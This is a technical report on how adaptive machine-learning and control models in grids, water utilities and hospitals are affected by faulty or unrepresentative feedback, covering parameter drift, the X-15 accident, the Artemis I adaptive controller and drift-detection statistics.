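# Learning from corrupted or unrepresentative feedback in adaptive models deployed in critical infrastructure

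## Adaptive models in infrastructure and the feedback they learn from

Critical infrastructure means the systems whose failure would endanger public safety, health or the economy, such as electricity grids, waterworks, hospitals and transport networks. Their operators increasingly use machine learning, in which software derives its rules from data rather than from a programmer's instructions. Typical tasks are forecasting electricity demand, spotting equipment that is about to fail and estimating which patients are likely to deteriorate. An adaptive model's parameters (the internal numbers that determine its output), thresholds or stored memory change after deployment in response to new data, whereas a locked model stays fixed until people replace it.

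A deployed model learns from feedback, which can be measurements, recorded outcomes, corrections by staff, or rewards (numerical scores for how well an action turned out). Feedback allows the model to keep up with changes in demand, machinery or patients. But an error in the feedback, such as a reading from a miscalibrated sensor or a falsified record, can change the model itself as well as a single prediction. The consequences depend on where the model is used. *Load-Bearing*, a Carnegie Endowment paper by Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026), contrasts a bank, where a failing model may produce an unneeded fraud alert, with an electric or water utility, where a failing control system may cut off the supply.

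### Operational technology and its levels

The computers and devices that monitor and control physical processes are called operational technology (OT), to distinguish them from the information technology (IT) used in offices. At a town's water tank, for example, a sensor measures the water level. A controller, a small industrial computer, compares that reading with the level the operators have set and switches a pump on or off. The pump is an actuator, a device that changes the physical process. Readings and commands also go to a supervisory system, where staff watch screens and alarms, and to a data historian, a database that keeps time-stamped measurements for later analysis.

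Engineers commonly arrange this equipment in levels using the Purdue model. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), written by the US cybersecurity agency CISA with eight partner agencies from seven countries, lists uses of AI at each level, some established and others potential.

| Level | At the water utility | Uses of AI |
|---|---|---|
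| 0: field devices | Level sensor, pump | Source of training data |
| 1: local controllers | Controller that switches the pump | Small pre-trained models for local anomaly detection, load balancing or holding a safe state |
| 2: local supervision | Control-room screens for one process | Early signs of equipment trouble |
| 3: site-wide supervision | Data historian | Maintenance predictions, recommendations to operators |
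| 4 and 5: business networks | Planning and accounts | Workflow, combined analysis of OT and office data, threat detection |

Predictive models are typically used at levels 0 to 3, and large language models, the kind behind chatbots, at levels 4 and 5, sometimes on data exported from the plant. A level 1 controller may run a pre-trained model without learning anything itself. The learning may instead take place at a higher level, where the historian holds months of data, with the controller receiving a new version later.

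### The learning cycle

Suppose the utility adds a model that predicts how much water the town will draw each evening, so that the pump can fill the tank in time. Sensors measure the tank level, the temperature and the recent flow, and the model uses these readings to predict that the town will use 400 cubic metres. The controller, or an operator following the model's advice, decides how long to run the pump based on this prediction. The town then uses 460 cubic metres, which the flow meter measures and the historian records beside the prediction. A training program updates the model by adjusting its parameters so that it will predict a higher figure for a similar evening. Finally, the utility releases the updated model into service for the next evening.

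Measurement, prediction, action, observation, recording, update and release therefore form a loop, and an error at any stage can affect all the others. If the flow meter reads 15% too high, the prediction of 400 may have been correct, but the update will still make the model's predictions worse.

The steps run at very different speeds. The feedback delay is the time between a prediction and its recorded outcome, and it limits how soon anyone can notice a bad update. Updating a model and releasing the new version are separate steps, although some systems perform them together. A utility can compute a new version overnight and keep the old one running until someone has checked the new one.

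### Locked models and kinds of adaptation

If a model is locked, the historian still records data, but the model does not change until people decide to build another.

Periodic retraining is the mildest departure from this. New York's grid operator, NYISO, forecasts demand with neural networks (layered models with many adjustable parameters) and simpler regression models, and re-estimates its day-ahead models before June each year. A faulty record cannot affect the parameters between re-estimations, but each re-estimation takes in a whole year of new records at once. An operator also has to choose how far back the data should go. *Sustainable Machine Learning Retraining* (Poenaru-Olaru, Sallou and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a sliding window, which keeps only the newest data, from retraining on the full history. A sliding window drops old errors sooner, but it contains fewer records,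 so each new error has more influence on the model.

Continuous online updating adjusts the model after every record or small group of records, without full retraining. It responds fastest and leaves the least time for inspection. It also requires outcomes to be obtained promptly and with little effort, which is not possible in many settings. Poenaru-Olaru and colleagues favour updating in batches because, in some failure-prediction work, engineers must investigate the root cause of an incident before anyone can label it a failure.

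Other systems adapt without changing their parameters. An anomaly detector, which learns normal behaviour and raises an alarm when readings depart from it, may change only its alarm threshold. Other systems may draw on a growing set of past records. *Create Demand Forecast* (2023), a working procedure of ISO New England, the grid operator for six north-eastern US states, includes a program that looks for up to five past days that resemble the day ahead in weather and day of the week. Each day added to the database can change the program's output.

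An operator may combine several of these. The same procedure runs "fast" neural networks, which rely on the last two days of demand and weather, alongside "regular" ones that weigh recent data evenly. A human forecaster reviews each model's accuracy over the past seven days and sets its share in the final forecast. Recent feedback therefore affects the forecast through both the software and the forecaster's judgement, and the forecaster can discount a model that has become inaccurate.

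### Four uses and their feedback

Electricity demand forecasting has the best feedback of the four. Meters record the true demand within hours, although a forecast made six days ahead can't be checked until that day arrives. According to Zheng (2025), in *AI in Grid Operations and Planning*, New England's grid operator has used neural networks to forecast demand for over 20 years, with a target error of 1.8% from October to May and 2.6% in summer. He calls it the most successful application of machine learning in grid operations. Under the 2023 procedure, staff issue forecasts by 5:30 and 9:30 each morning, and redo them if actual demand differs from the forecast by more than 400 megawatts and they expect the gap to last.

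Adoption varies among other grid operators. After six operators from three continents met in September 2024, AEMO, the Australian market operator, reported that most were exploring machine learning for operational forecasts. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), by the Texas operator ERCOT, describes industry adoption as ranging from minimal to full integration. At the time, ERCOT was using machine learning to forecast battery charge and large flexible loads, and to detect anomalies in market prices.

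An anomaly detector in a water plant receives pressure and flow readings every few seconds, but no labels showing which readings were normal. A technician has to inspect the equipment to confirm this, perhaps days later, and may never do so if no alarm sounded. *Adaptive Anomaly Detection for Identifying Attacks in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Moriano, Hespeler and colleagues, 2024) reviews research published from 2013 to 2023 on detectors for computer-controlled physical systems, collecting 397 papers and analysing 65 of them closely. It describes full, incremental and hybrid retraining, and finds that most work made either the data processing or the model adaptive, but rarely both. The review is evidence that adaptive detectors are being actively developed, but it doesn't count how many water plants use them.

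Models that predict equipment failure learn from sensor histories and maintenance records. CISA describes a fictional industrial generator whose operator wants 30 days' warning of a breakdown. It can take up to a month to find out whether such a warning was right, and if a crew replaces the suspect part at once, nobody may ever know. Failures are also rare. Poenaru-Olaru and colleagues used data-centre records with about 7 million daily entries for hard drives, of which only 0.05%, or some 3,500, preceded a failure. The model's ability to recognise a failing drive depends on those few entries.

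A utility survey by the consultancy Deloitte found that asset condition monitoring and early fault detection were among the most widely deployed uses of AI. It put deployment across infrastructure maintenance at between 35% and 52%, depending on the task, but these rates don't distinguish adaptive models from locked ones. The most detailed evidence on updating comes from computing, where Poenaru-Olaru and colleagues describe periodic retraining as the usual practice. They tested retraining schedules on three data-centre datasets, one daily, one weekly and one monthly. Energy use is one reason not to retrain constantly. In their experiments, retraining only on evidence of change used up to 40% less energy than a fixed schedule, provided that the method for detecting change was reliable.

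Hospital risk scores estimate the chance of outcomes such as a patient developing sepsis, needing intensive care or returning within 30 days. The feedback is the later entry in the patient's record, which arrives hours to weeks after the score. The US health department's technology office, ASTP/ONC, found that 71% of the hospitals answering its 2024 survey used predictive AI inside their electronic records, up from 66% a year earlier. They used it mostly to predict the course of inpatients' illness, and 79% of them evaluated or monitored at least some models after introducing them. Among hospitals in a larger group, 86% used predictive AI, compared with 37% of independent hospitals.

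The evidence that clinical risk scores are updated is much weaker than the evidence that they are monitored. *Implementation and Updating of Clinical Prediction Models* (Saelmans, Seinen and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 37 publications on 56 models that had entered clinical use. Developers had updated seven of the models (13%). Four of the updates were recalibrations, which bring predicted risks back into line with observed frequencies, and two removed predictors. The publication on the seventh did not describe the method. Only one model had a reported interval between development and update, which was two years. The true share of updated models could be higher than 13%, because hospitals may have made later changes that no journal article records. Even so, the review suggests that the typical hospital risk score is a locked model that is occasionally repaired, rather than a system that learns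 from each patient.

Figures covering all sectors are less detailed. American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) cites a figure of 60% for AI adoption among US infrastructure operators, but this includes AI of any sort, not only models that learn in service. The strongest evidence that models adapt regularly is in demand forecasting, where outcomes are plentiful and arrive quickly.

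### How feedback goes wrong

Corrupted feedback consists of incorrect records. Unrepresentative feedback can mislead a model even though every record is accurate, because it over- or under-samples the situations the model must handle. Some problems don't fit neatly into either category, and sorting them by cause is more useful.

- The world changes, so that old records describe conditions that no longer hold, a problem known as drift. After households install solar panels, last year's midday demand is too high a guide to this year's.
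- Outcomes are missing for some cases, and the recorded ones differ from the rest. A water company that digs only where a model predicts a leak learns little about the pipes it leaves in the ground.
- The model's output alters the outcome, which creates a feedback loop between prediction and data. A high risk score brings a patient early treatment, the patient recovers, and the record then shows a high score followed by no illness.
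- The model's own outputs return as training data. Software fills a gap in the historian with a model's estimate, and the next retraining run treats the estimate as a measurement.
- Faults and mistakes put wrong values in the record. A level sensor sticks at three metres while the tank empties.
- An attacker falsifies training data to change what the model learns, which is called data poisoning. Altered pressure records could lead a retrained anomaly detector to accept a dangerous pressure as normal.

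These causes can overlap. A sudden fall in recorded water use may reflect a closed factory, a broken meter or a falsified record. If a factory has closed, the right response is to update the model. If the meter is broken or the record is falsified, the right response is to keep the data out.

### Why freezing the model is no complete answer

Because all of these defects enter through learning, an operator could freeze the model. This prevents bad records from changing the model in service and gives engineers a fixed version to test, but a frozen model cannot adapt when conditions change. CISA warns that AI models in OT can lose accuracy over time, for example when a production process changes, and advises operators to keep refining them with new plant data. New England's forecasters faced this problem with solar panels on customers' premises, which reduce the demand that the grid has to supply.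 They revised their procedure in 2019 to include solar information and added a separate step for solar forecasts in 2023.

According to *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, even a static medical model of proven benefit cannot consistently improve patients' outcomes, because patients and their treatments also change over time. However, the article notes that frequent updates can introduce new biases and that there is little established guidance on how to make them.

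A locked model also continues to influence the records, because staff act on its predictions and its alarms determine which equipment gets inspected. Meanwhile, sensors keep failing. Engineers are likely to train the model's replacement on those same records, so freezing a model only delays the use of defective feedback in training, and a longer delay may leave more of that feedback to sort out.

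## How bad feedback moves a model's parameters

The damage that a faulty record does depends on the update rule, the formula that turns new records into changes in a model's parameters. Most machine-learning models use some form of gradient descent. A training program measures the model's error on a record, calculates which way each parameter would have to move to reduce that error, and moves it a small step in that direction. For a model that predicts an outcome x by multiplying an input z by a parameter θ, and that measures its error as half the squared difference, the rule is

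θ(new) = θ(old) + η × z × (x − θ(old) × z)

The learning rate η scales the step, and the bracket holds the prediction error. The update is the same whether or not x is true. A record that strongly contradicts the model moves its parameters a long way, and false records often contradict it strongly.

### The running average and its memory

If z is always 1, the model is just a running estimate m of some quantity, such as a town's usual evening demand for water. The rule then reduces to a running average:

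m(t) = λm(t−1) + (1−λ)x(t)

Here x(t) is the newest record, and the forgetting factor λ, which equals 1 − η, is the share of the old estimate kept at each update. Suppose λ is 0.99 and the estimate is correct. A single error of 50 units moves the average by 0.01 × 50, or 0.5. If 100 records in a row are each off by 5 units in the same direction, the average moves by 5 × (1 − 0.99^100), or about 3.2. A simple check for extreme values would probably catch the single large error but miss the smaller ones, which together move the average about six times as far.

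Forgetting helps the model recover once clean data returns. Each clean record removes 1% of the remaining error, so the error halves about every 69 records. If the fault persists, forgetting gives no protection, and the average keeps moving until it is wrong by the full 5 units.

A different λ changes all of these figures together. The last column gives the share of ordinary random noise, measured by standard deviation, that remains in the average if errors in successive records are independent.

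| λ | Shift from one record wrong by 50 | Shift from 100 records wrong by 5 | Records needed to halve the error | Noise remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 5 | 5.0 | 7 | 23% |
| 0.99 | 0.5 | 3.2 | 69 | 7% |
| 0.999 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 693 | 2% |

The stability that makes the model with λ = 0.999 look safest also makes it slow to learn real changes. If demand rises by 5 units, this model has learned only 0.5 units of the rise after 100 records, while the model with λ = 0.9 has learned practically all of it. No choice of λ removes this trade-off between adapting quickly and staying stable, because a true rise of 5 units and a meter that reads 5 units too high produce identical records. Robust averages limit the influence of extreme values, so they do little to correct a small, steady error.

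With a high learning rate, a faulty input can also make updates increase the model's error. After an update, the error on the same record is (1 − ηz²) times what it was before, where η is the learning rate and z is the input. With η = 0.01 and an input of 10, this factor is zero, so one update removes the whole error. If a faulty sensor doubles the input to 20, the factor becomes −3, so the update triples the error and reverses its sign. Further updates on such records increase the error each time, even if every recorded outcome is correct.

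### A gain that only rises

Engineers met these problems early in adaptive control, the design of controllers that adjust their own parameters while they run. They wanted such controllers for machinery whose behaviour they could not predict well enough to fix the settings in advance. Control engineers call the machinery being controlled, such as a pump or an aircraft, the plant.

Let y be the deviation of the plant's output from its target. A simple controller applies the input −ky, pushing back in proportion to the deviation, and the gain k determines how hard it pushes. Suppose that the plant obeys dy/dt = ay + input, where a is an unknown constant. With the controller connected, dy/dt = (a − k)y, so the deviation dies away if k is larger than a. An engineer who doesn't know a can let the controller find a sufficient gain by itself, using the rule

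dk/dt = γy²

where γ is the speed of adaptation. The gain rises while there is a deviation and stops rising when the deviation has gone. A short proof shows that this works. Take any gain k* above a, and define V = y²/2 + (k − k*)²/(2γ). Its rate of change is −(k* − a)y², which is never positive, so neither y nor k can run away.

The proof assumes a perfect sensor. Suppose instead that the plant is exactly on target, that γ = 1, and that the sensor adds random noise with a mean square of 0.01 (a typical error of 0.1). The squared errors are never negative, so they cannot cancel, and the gain climbs by an average of 0.01 a second, or 36 an hour, although nothing needs correcting.

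A rising gain would be harmless if the plant responded instantly, as the equation assumes. Real valves, motors and sensors take time to respond, and engineers call such omitted behaviour unmodelled dynamics. If the gain is high enough, a delayed correction arrives after the deviation has reversed and makes it larger. For a plant with a = 0 and a delay of 0.1 seconds, the loop becomes unstable once the gain exceeds about 15.7. A gain that starts at zero and rises by 0.01 a second reaches that value in about 26 minutes.

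This process is called parameter drift, and an operator who monitors only the output may get little warning of it. *Deadzone-Adapted Disturbance Suppression Control for Strict-Feedback Systems* (2024) gives a worked example in which an unprotected adaptive controller regulates the output very well under a persistent disturbance while its internal parameters grow without bound.

### Data that leave the parameters undetermined

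Parameters drift more easily when the data vary too little. Suppose a water utility predicts demand as a + b × temperature, with correct values a = 200 and b = 10. During a month when every evening is at 20 °C, demand is always 400. But a = 400 with b = 0 also predicts 400, as do countless other combinations, so the utility cannot tell from that month's records which values are correct.

Now suppose the temperature sensor jitters slightly around 20 °C. Its readings go up and down while demand stays the same, as if temperature had no effect, so gradient updates slowly lower b towards zero and raise a to compensate. The predictions stay accurate throughout the month. On the first evening at 30 °C, a model whose b has reached zero predicts 400 when the town uses 500.

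A condition called persistent excitation rules out this ambiguity. It requires the inputs to vary enough, within every time window of some fixed length, to identify all the parameters. Formally, if φ is the vector of inputs that the parameters multiply, the integral of φφᵀ over each window must be at least αI, where α is a positive constant and I is the identity matrix. For the water model, this means different temperatures must keep recurring.

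Neural networks have many more parameters to estimate. The survey *Neural Network-based Control Systems with Application to Flight Control* (2026) warns that without persistent excitation, their weights may drift to very large values and produce a high-gain controller.

A model's parameters are identifiable only when its data vary enough, and a good controller reduces that variation by keeping the plant steady. Operators can restore it by adding deliberate test signals, but these disturb the process they are trying to stabilize. Even varied data won't correct a biased sensor. If the flow meter reads 15% high at every temperature, the model will converge on the wrong values.

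### The Rohrs examples

By the end of the 1970s, theorists had proved that several adaptive control methods were stable. The proofs assumed that the designer knew the plant's relative degree, a measure of how directly its output responds to its input. *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues, 1983) showed what could happen when that assumption was false.

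In the simulation, the controller treated the plant as a simple first-order system, one that responds to a push by settling smoothly. The plant also had a well-damped component that the controller's design left out, which responded about 15 times as fast. The controller adjusted two gains to make the plant imitate a reference model.

When the target signal contained an oscillation at 16.1 radians per second (about 2.6 cycles per second), the output and both gains grew until the system became unstable. At that frequency the loop delayed the signal by half a cycle, so corrections reinforced the error. A target oscillating at 8 radians per second, which the loop delayed by less than half a cycle, caused no instability.

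The results with disturbances were more worrying because a designer can choose the targets but not the disturbances. With a constant target and a disturbance at 8 radians per second, the output appeared to settle into a small, steady oscillation, but the feedback gain kept drifting until the controller became unstable. A constant disturbance had the same effect, though it had to be much larger to produce it in a similar time.

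The cause is the update rule, which multiplies the error by a measured signal and adds up the result over time. If the error and the signal both contain an oscillation at the same frequency, with amplitudes a and c and a phase difference φ, their product has an average of ½ac cos φ. Unless the two oscillations are exactly a quarter-cycle apart, this average isn't zero, and the parameter grows steadily. Rohrs and colleagues found that the time to instability is inversely proportional to the square of the disturbance that remains in the output. Halving the disturbance therefore quadruples that time, but the system still eventually fails if the disturbance persists.

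Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1985) concluded that engineers could not use the existing adaptive algorithms with confidence. They supported this with proofs about the update rule, a partly heuristic argument about the whole loop, and simulations, but did not test a physical plant. The conclusion was controversial. The editor's note to the journal version describes years of discussion among specialists and introduces a commentary by the control theorist Karl Åström. But the objection applied to unmodified update rules, and much of the later research went into modifying them.

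### Dead zone, leakage and projection

A dead zone switches off learning when the error is small. *Contraction Metrics in Adaptive Nonlinear Control* (2019) applies an ordinary update rule above a threshold and sets the rate of change to zero below it. In the drifting-gain example, a threshold of 0.3 is three times the typical noise. If the noise follows a bell curve, the few readings beyond the threshold still push the gain up, but only by about 0.0003 a second, so it takes some 15 hours instead of 26 minutes to reach the unstable region. Drift stops completely only if the noise never crosses the threshold. The drawback is that the controller also ignores real deviations smaller than 0.3.

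Leakage, or sigma-modification, continually pulls the parameter back. The rule becomes

dk/dt = γy² − σk

With γ = 1, a mean square of 0.01 and a leakage coefficient σ of 0.01, the noise adds 0.01 to the gain k each second and the leak removes 0.01 × k. The two balance when k = 1, so the gain stays there, far below the unstable region. In one-second steps, the rule becomes k(new) = 0.99k(old) + y², where 0.99 plays the same role as the forgetting factor in the running average. Machine-learning engineers use an equivalent term called weight decay.

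The leak reduces the gain whether noise has built it up or the plant requires it. If a = 2, the gain must reach 2 to stop the deviation growing, and holding it there against the leak requires y² = 0.02. Even without noise, the output therefore settles about 0.14 from the target.

The size of this leftover error depends on a, which the designer doesn't know. *Global Stability Notions to Enhance the Rigor and Robustness of Adaptive Control* (2024) makes this criticism in general terms, and adds that leakage causes poor transient behaviour and makes the parameter estimates unreliable. A variant, e-modification, makes the leak proportional to the size of the error, so the leak fades as the controller approaches its target.

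Projection sets a hard limit on how far a parameter can move. If the designer caps the gain at 10, noise still drives it up to 10 in about 17 minutes, but no further. With several parameters, the rule keeps them inside a permitted region by removing the part of any update that would take them across the boundary. *Robust adaptive droop control for DC microgrids* (2017) applies projection to small direct-current power networks, where disturbances and modelling errors could otherwise make the controller's parameters drift until the system became unstable.

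In experiments on controlling the pressure in a rocket, *Adaptive Pressure Control for Use in Variable-Thrust Rocket Development* (2017) found that projection prevented drift but that there was no well-defined procedure for setting the bound on the parameters. One suggestion was to run the controller several times without projection and see how far its parameters moved, which is practical on a test stand but much less so on a working substation.

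In *Adaptive Control of Scalar Plants in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, Hussain, Matsutani and colleagues (2013) proved that projection keeps every signal bounded for a class of plants that includes the Rohrs example, whatever the target signal. Earlier results were mostly qualitative or local, and often required persistent excitation. The proof covers plants with a single state variable and does not guarantee accuracy. *Robust adaptive control in the presence of unmodeled dynamics*, an MIT thesis, notes that finding practically meaningful stability margins for adaptive systems remained an open problem long after the early 1980s, and offers a solution for one class of linear plants.

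All these remedies limit how far bad feedback can move a parameter, without identifying which feedback is bad. They were designed for faults and noise, but guarantees against an attacker who chooses the records require different learning rules.

### The X-15 accident

An adaptive control system was involved in a fatal X-15 accident sixteen years before the Rohrs paper. The X-15 was a rocket-powered research aircraft that climbed from dense air almost into vacuum and returned within minutes. The same movement of a control surface could turn it sharply in dense air and hardly at all in thin air. One of the three aircraft carried the MH-96, an adaptive system that set its own gains.

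NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) describes a system that raised each gain until the control loop was on the verge of instability and began to oscillate, then adjusted the gain to keep the oscillation below a preset size. The system used the oscillation in its own control signals as feedback, and errors in that feedback could make it set the gain too low or too high. Electrical noise, turbulence and the pilot's stick movements could resemble oscillation, which made the system cut the gain when the aircraft still needed it. Large or rapid commands could saturate the electronics and hide a real oscillation, and the gain then rose past the stable limit. This made the aircraft briefly uncontrollable in roll on two flights.

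The system nevertheless had a good record. It flew 65 times, and NASA judged the aircraft that carried it superior to the two fixed-gain X-15s for flights out of the atmosphere. The pilot, Major Michael Adams, died on the system's last flight, on 15 November 1967.

*The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident* (Barshi, Statler and Orr) reconstructs the flight second by second. One minute after release from the carrier aircraft, the motor of a wing-tip experiment began arcing and disturbed the electrical system for nearly three minutes. Adams reported warning lights for the flight computer and instruments, and ground control acknowledged them and let the mission continue. The nose started to drift to the right. Then the dampers disengaged, which are automatic loops that suppress unwanted rotation in pitch and roll. Adams switched to manual control of the small thrusters that steer the aircraft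 in thin air, and just under four minutes after release he reported a spin.

The pilot came out of the spin about half a minute later, in an inverted dive. Seven seconds after that, the MH-96 went into a limit cycle, a self-sustaining oscillation that drove the control surfaces back and forth across their full range as fast as they could move. The aircraft began to break up 17 seconds later.

Many of the accident's causes had nothing to do with adaptation. Barshi and colleagues trace it to management not requiring environmental testing of the experiment's equipment. They also note that the aircraft wasn't designed to alert Adams that his data might be wrong, and that ground control didn't alert him either. They think ground control could very likely have saved the aircraft by aborting the mission at the first clear signs of malfunction. They also point to an attitude display with two modes,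 which Adams may have misread.

Accounts differ on whether the pilot was disoriented. Popular Science's *In a Fight Between a Pilot and his Aircraft* reports that the investigation counted vertigo as a contributing factor. Barshi and colleagues consider this speculation and find no evidence that vertigo affected his flying during the boost phase or the experimental manoeuvres.

The adaptive system's contribution was clearest at the end of the flight. Barshi and colleagues attribute the break-up to structural loads from the limit cycle, and note that engineers already knew the system tended to oscillate near maximum gain. Adams was supposed to switch the system off when he took manual control, which would probably have prevented the oscillation, but the evidence indicates he forgot. The 1971 account similarly describes saturation after the spin, which removed damping and effective control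 until the loads exceeded what the structure could bear.

The MH-96 may also have contributed earlier. It engaged the thrusters automatically based on its gain values, so electrical noise that lowered the gains could have interrupted the thrusters. This would fit the intermittent thruster control Barshi and colleagues describe, although other electrical effects could also explain it.

In the 2008 conference paper *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky tested a control-theory explanation by simulating the aircraft with a reconstructed MH-96. They represented the electrical fault as an 80% loss of effectiveness in one control surface. The simulated aircraft drifted in heading by about 15 degrees, went into a spinning dive and developed oscillating gains, much as the real one had. Dydek and colleagues concluded that the gains, though adjustable, were inadequate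 for such a large change. They also designed a modern adaptive controller to allow for uncertain parameters and saturated actuators, and it recovered in the same simulation.

However, the 80% figure was their assumption, and the simulation did not reproduce the excessive wing-rocking manoeuvre or the recovery from the spin. The simulation shows that the MH-96 could fail in this way, but not how much the gains contributed to the real accident. Their claim that today's controllers would have completed all of the roughly 200 X-15 flights safely goes well beyond this evidence.

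The MH-96's gain depended on a signal that could be confused with noise or hidden by saturation, and the system was designed to operate at the edge of stability. Its failure was different from the slow drift in the Rohrs examples. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) reports that, as of 2014, the X-15 crash was the only aerospace flight accident to have killed crew on a vehicle with adaptive flight control. That count is only partly reassuring, because few crewed vehicles had carried such systems.

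### What learning-based control has kept

Neural-network controllers have far more parameters than the MH-96, but their designers still rely on the same remedies. The 2026 survey of neural flight control lists dead zones, projection, sigma-modification and e-modification as the ways to stop weights from drifting. *Adaptive Robust Output Regulation of Uncertain Linear Time-Varying Systems* (2026) combines a dead zone with projection so that the controller can work without persistent excitation. *Performance-based Adaptation Termination for Preventing Parameter Drift in Adaptive Vibration Suppression* (2026) extends the logic of the dead zone by using a performance criterion to decide when to stop adaptation.

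Engineers applied these ideas to NASA's Space Launch System, the rocket that launched the Artemis I mission in November 2022, where a failure would be very serious. *Path to First Flight of Adaptive Augmenting Control* (VanZwieten, Wall and colleagues, 2023) describes an adaptive component that multiplies a conventional controller's commands by a single gain for each axis. The gain rises when the rocket responds more sluggishly than a reference model and falls when the commands contain rapid oscillation, an idea borrowed from the X-15. Unlike the X-15's MH-96 controller, the system does not raise its gain to search for the stability limit.

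A leakage term pulls the gain back towards 1, the value at which the conventional controller acts alone, whereas ordinary leakage pulls towards zero even if zero is unsafe. Hard limits also bound the gain, at 0.5 and 2.0 in the earlier version. VanZwieten and colleagues report that engineers checked the rocket's stability with the gain held at each limit, so that even if bad feedback pushed the gain that far, the rocket would stay within a range they had analysed. The designers could prove stability for the error-driven and leakage terms, but they knew of no such proof for the term that responds to oscillation and used approximate frequency analysis instead.

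During the Artemis I ascent, the gains mostly stayed within 10% of 1. The main exception, which engineers had expected, was in yaw as the boosters burned out and their thrust became uneven. Because the rocket behaved much as predicted, the flight showed that the adaptive system did no harm, but hardly tested its ability to prevent a loss of control if the rocket behaved differently. The evidence for that ability comes from simulations of extreme conditions and from tests on an F/A-18 jet, in which the system suppressed a structural vibration that engineers had deliberately made unstable.

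## Detecting change and deciding when to retrain

An operator can ease the trade-off between adapting quickly and staying stable by updating the model only when conditions change. This requires a method for detecting change, called a drift detector, and a rule for what to do after an alarm. Drift here means a change in the data, not the parameter drift of adaptive controllers.

### Three kinds of drift

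Let X be a model's inputs and Y the outcome it predicts. P(X) describes how often each combination of inputs occurs, P(Y) how often each outcome occurs, and P(Y|X) how likely each outcome is for given inputs. Most predictive models estimate P(Y|X) or its mean.

In covariate shift, P(X) changes and P(Y|X) stays the same. A hot summer brings a water utility more evenings at 30 °C, but demand on a 30 °C evening is the same as before. A model that has learned the true relation needs no update, but one trained only on mild weather may fail.

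In label shift, P(Y), the frequency of each outcome, changes while P(X|Y), the distribution of inputs for each outcome, stays the same. Suppose 1% of a utility's pumps are about to fail, and a certain vibration occurs in 80% of failing pumps and 5% of healthy ones. A vibrating pump then has a 14% chance of being about to fail. If the fleet ages and the share of failing pumps rises to 5%, that chance becomes 46%, even though the vibration is as common as before within each group. A model that still predicts 14% ranks the pumps correctly but understates the risk for a vibrating pump by a factor of about three.

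In concept drift, P(Y|X) changes for reasons other than a new mix of outcomes. For example, household solar panels change the relation between sunshine and grid demand, and a demand model can learn the new relation only from demand recorded after the change.

Definitions of concept drift vary. *Towards Computational Performance Engineering for Unsupervised Concept Drift Detection* (2023) applies the term to any change in the joint distribution P(X,Y). *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (2023) describes another convention, in which a change in P(Y|X) is called real drift and a change in P(X) is called virtual drift.

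The pace of change matters as much as its kind. *Globalization for Scalable Short-term Load Forecasting* (2025) reports that in Alberta, Canada, the pandemic and wildfires changed electricity demand suddenly, renewable energy is changing it gradually, and extreme cold produces recurring winter peaks.

### Monitoring the model's errors

The most direct detector compares predictions with recorded outcomes and raises an alarm when errors grow. It can respond to any drift that makes predictions worse, but only once outcomes arrive. *Time to Retrain?* (2024) notes that such detectors need a label for every case, which is unrealistic for fast data streams. Recorded errors can also rise when a model is working well, for instance when crews prevent the failures it predicts.

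A single large error is easy to spot, but small, persistent ones are harder. Engineers have used cumulative sums to find them since the 1950s. Let y be the latest error, measured in standard deviations of its normal scatter. The detector keeps a running total

C(new) = max(0, C(old) + y − k)

and raises an alarm when C exceeds a threshold h. A second total tracks errors in the other direction. Subtracting the slack k at every reading lets ordinary scatter drain away. With k = 0.5, successive errors of 1.2, 0.3 and 1.6 take the total from 0 to 0.7, 0.5 and 1.6. According to *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, engineers generally set the slack to half the shift they want to detect quickly.

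*Using ARL (Average Run Length) to determine the performance*, a guide from the statistical software maker JMP, gives the average number of readings before an alarm for k = 0.5 and h = 5. It compares these averages with those of a simple check that raises an alarm only when a single reading is more than 3 standard deviations from normal.

| Lasting shift, in standard deviations | Cumulative sum | Single-reading check |
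|---|---|---|
| 0 (false alarm) | 465 | 370 |
| 0.25 | 139 | 281 |
| 0.5 | 38 | 155 |
| 1 | 10.4 | 44 |
| 2 | 4.0 | 6.3 |
| 3 | 2.6 | 2.0 |

A lasting shift of 1 adds an average of 0.5 to the total at each reading, so the total reaches the threshold of 5 in about ten readings. A shift of 0.4 is smaller than the slack, so without noise the total would stay at zero. With noise, the total crosses the threshold after about 60 readings on average. The detector is therefore slow to catch a lasting shift of 0.4, and it usually misses a shift of that size that ends after ten readings.

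The later the alarm, the more of the error the model learns. Suppose a flow meter starts reading 5 units too high, and demand normally has a standard deviation of 10 units. The detector needs 38 readings on average to catch a shift of half a standard deviation. By then, a running average with a forgetting factor of 0.99 has moved by about 1.6 units.

This calculation assumes that the detector measures errors against a fixed copy of the model. If it uses the adapting model's own errors, those errors shrink as the model learns the shift, so a fast-learning model can keep the detector from catching a faulty sensor. With a forgetting factor of 0.9, a lasting shift of one standard deviation raises the noise-free total to only about 1.7 before it starts to fall.

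False alarms limit how sensitive the detector can be. With a threshold of 5, a sensor gives a false alarm about once every 465 readings, which is just under five days if it reports every 15 minutes. A network of 29 such sensors would produce about six false alarms a day. By a standard approximation, raising the threshold to 8 increases the gap between false alarms to roughly 9,000 readings, but a shift of 1 then takes about 16 readings to detect instead of 10. These figures assume that the scatter in each reading is independent of the scatter in the one before, which is often untrue of real readings.

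An adaptive window changes how much history it keeps. The ADWIN method holds a window of recent errors and repeatedly splits it into an older and a newer part. If their averages differ by more than chance would explain, it discards the older part. The window grows in steady periods and shrinks after a change, so it is useful for choosing training data as well as for raising alarms. Small shifts still take time to confirm, because halving the size of a shift roughly quadruples the number of readings needed to distinguish it from noise.

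### Comparing inputs without outcomes

When outcomes arrive late or never, an operator can compare recent inputs with those in the training data. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares one input at a time by finding the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. The population stability index (PSI) sorts values into bins and adds up (p − q) × ln(p/q), where p and q are the new and old shares in each bin. If the share of hot evenings rises from 10% to 30%, the index is 0.27, above the 0.25 that analysts often treat as a large change. This is covariate shift, however, so a model that already captures the effect of temperature correctly would need no update.

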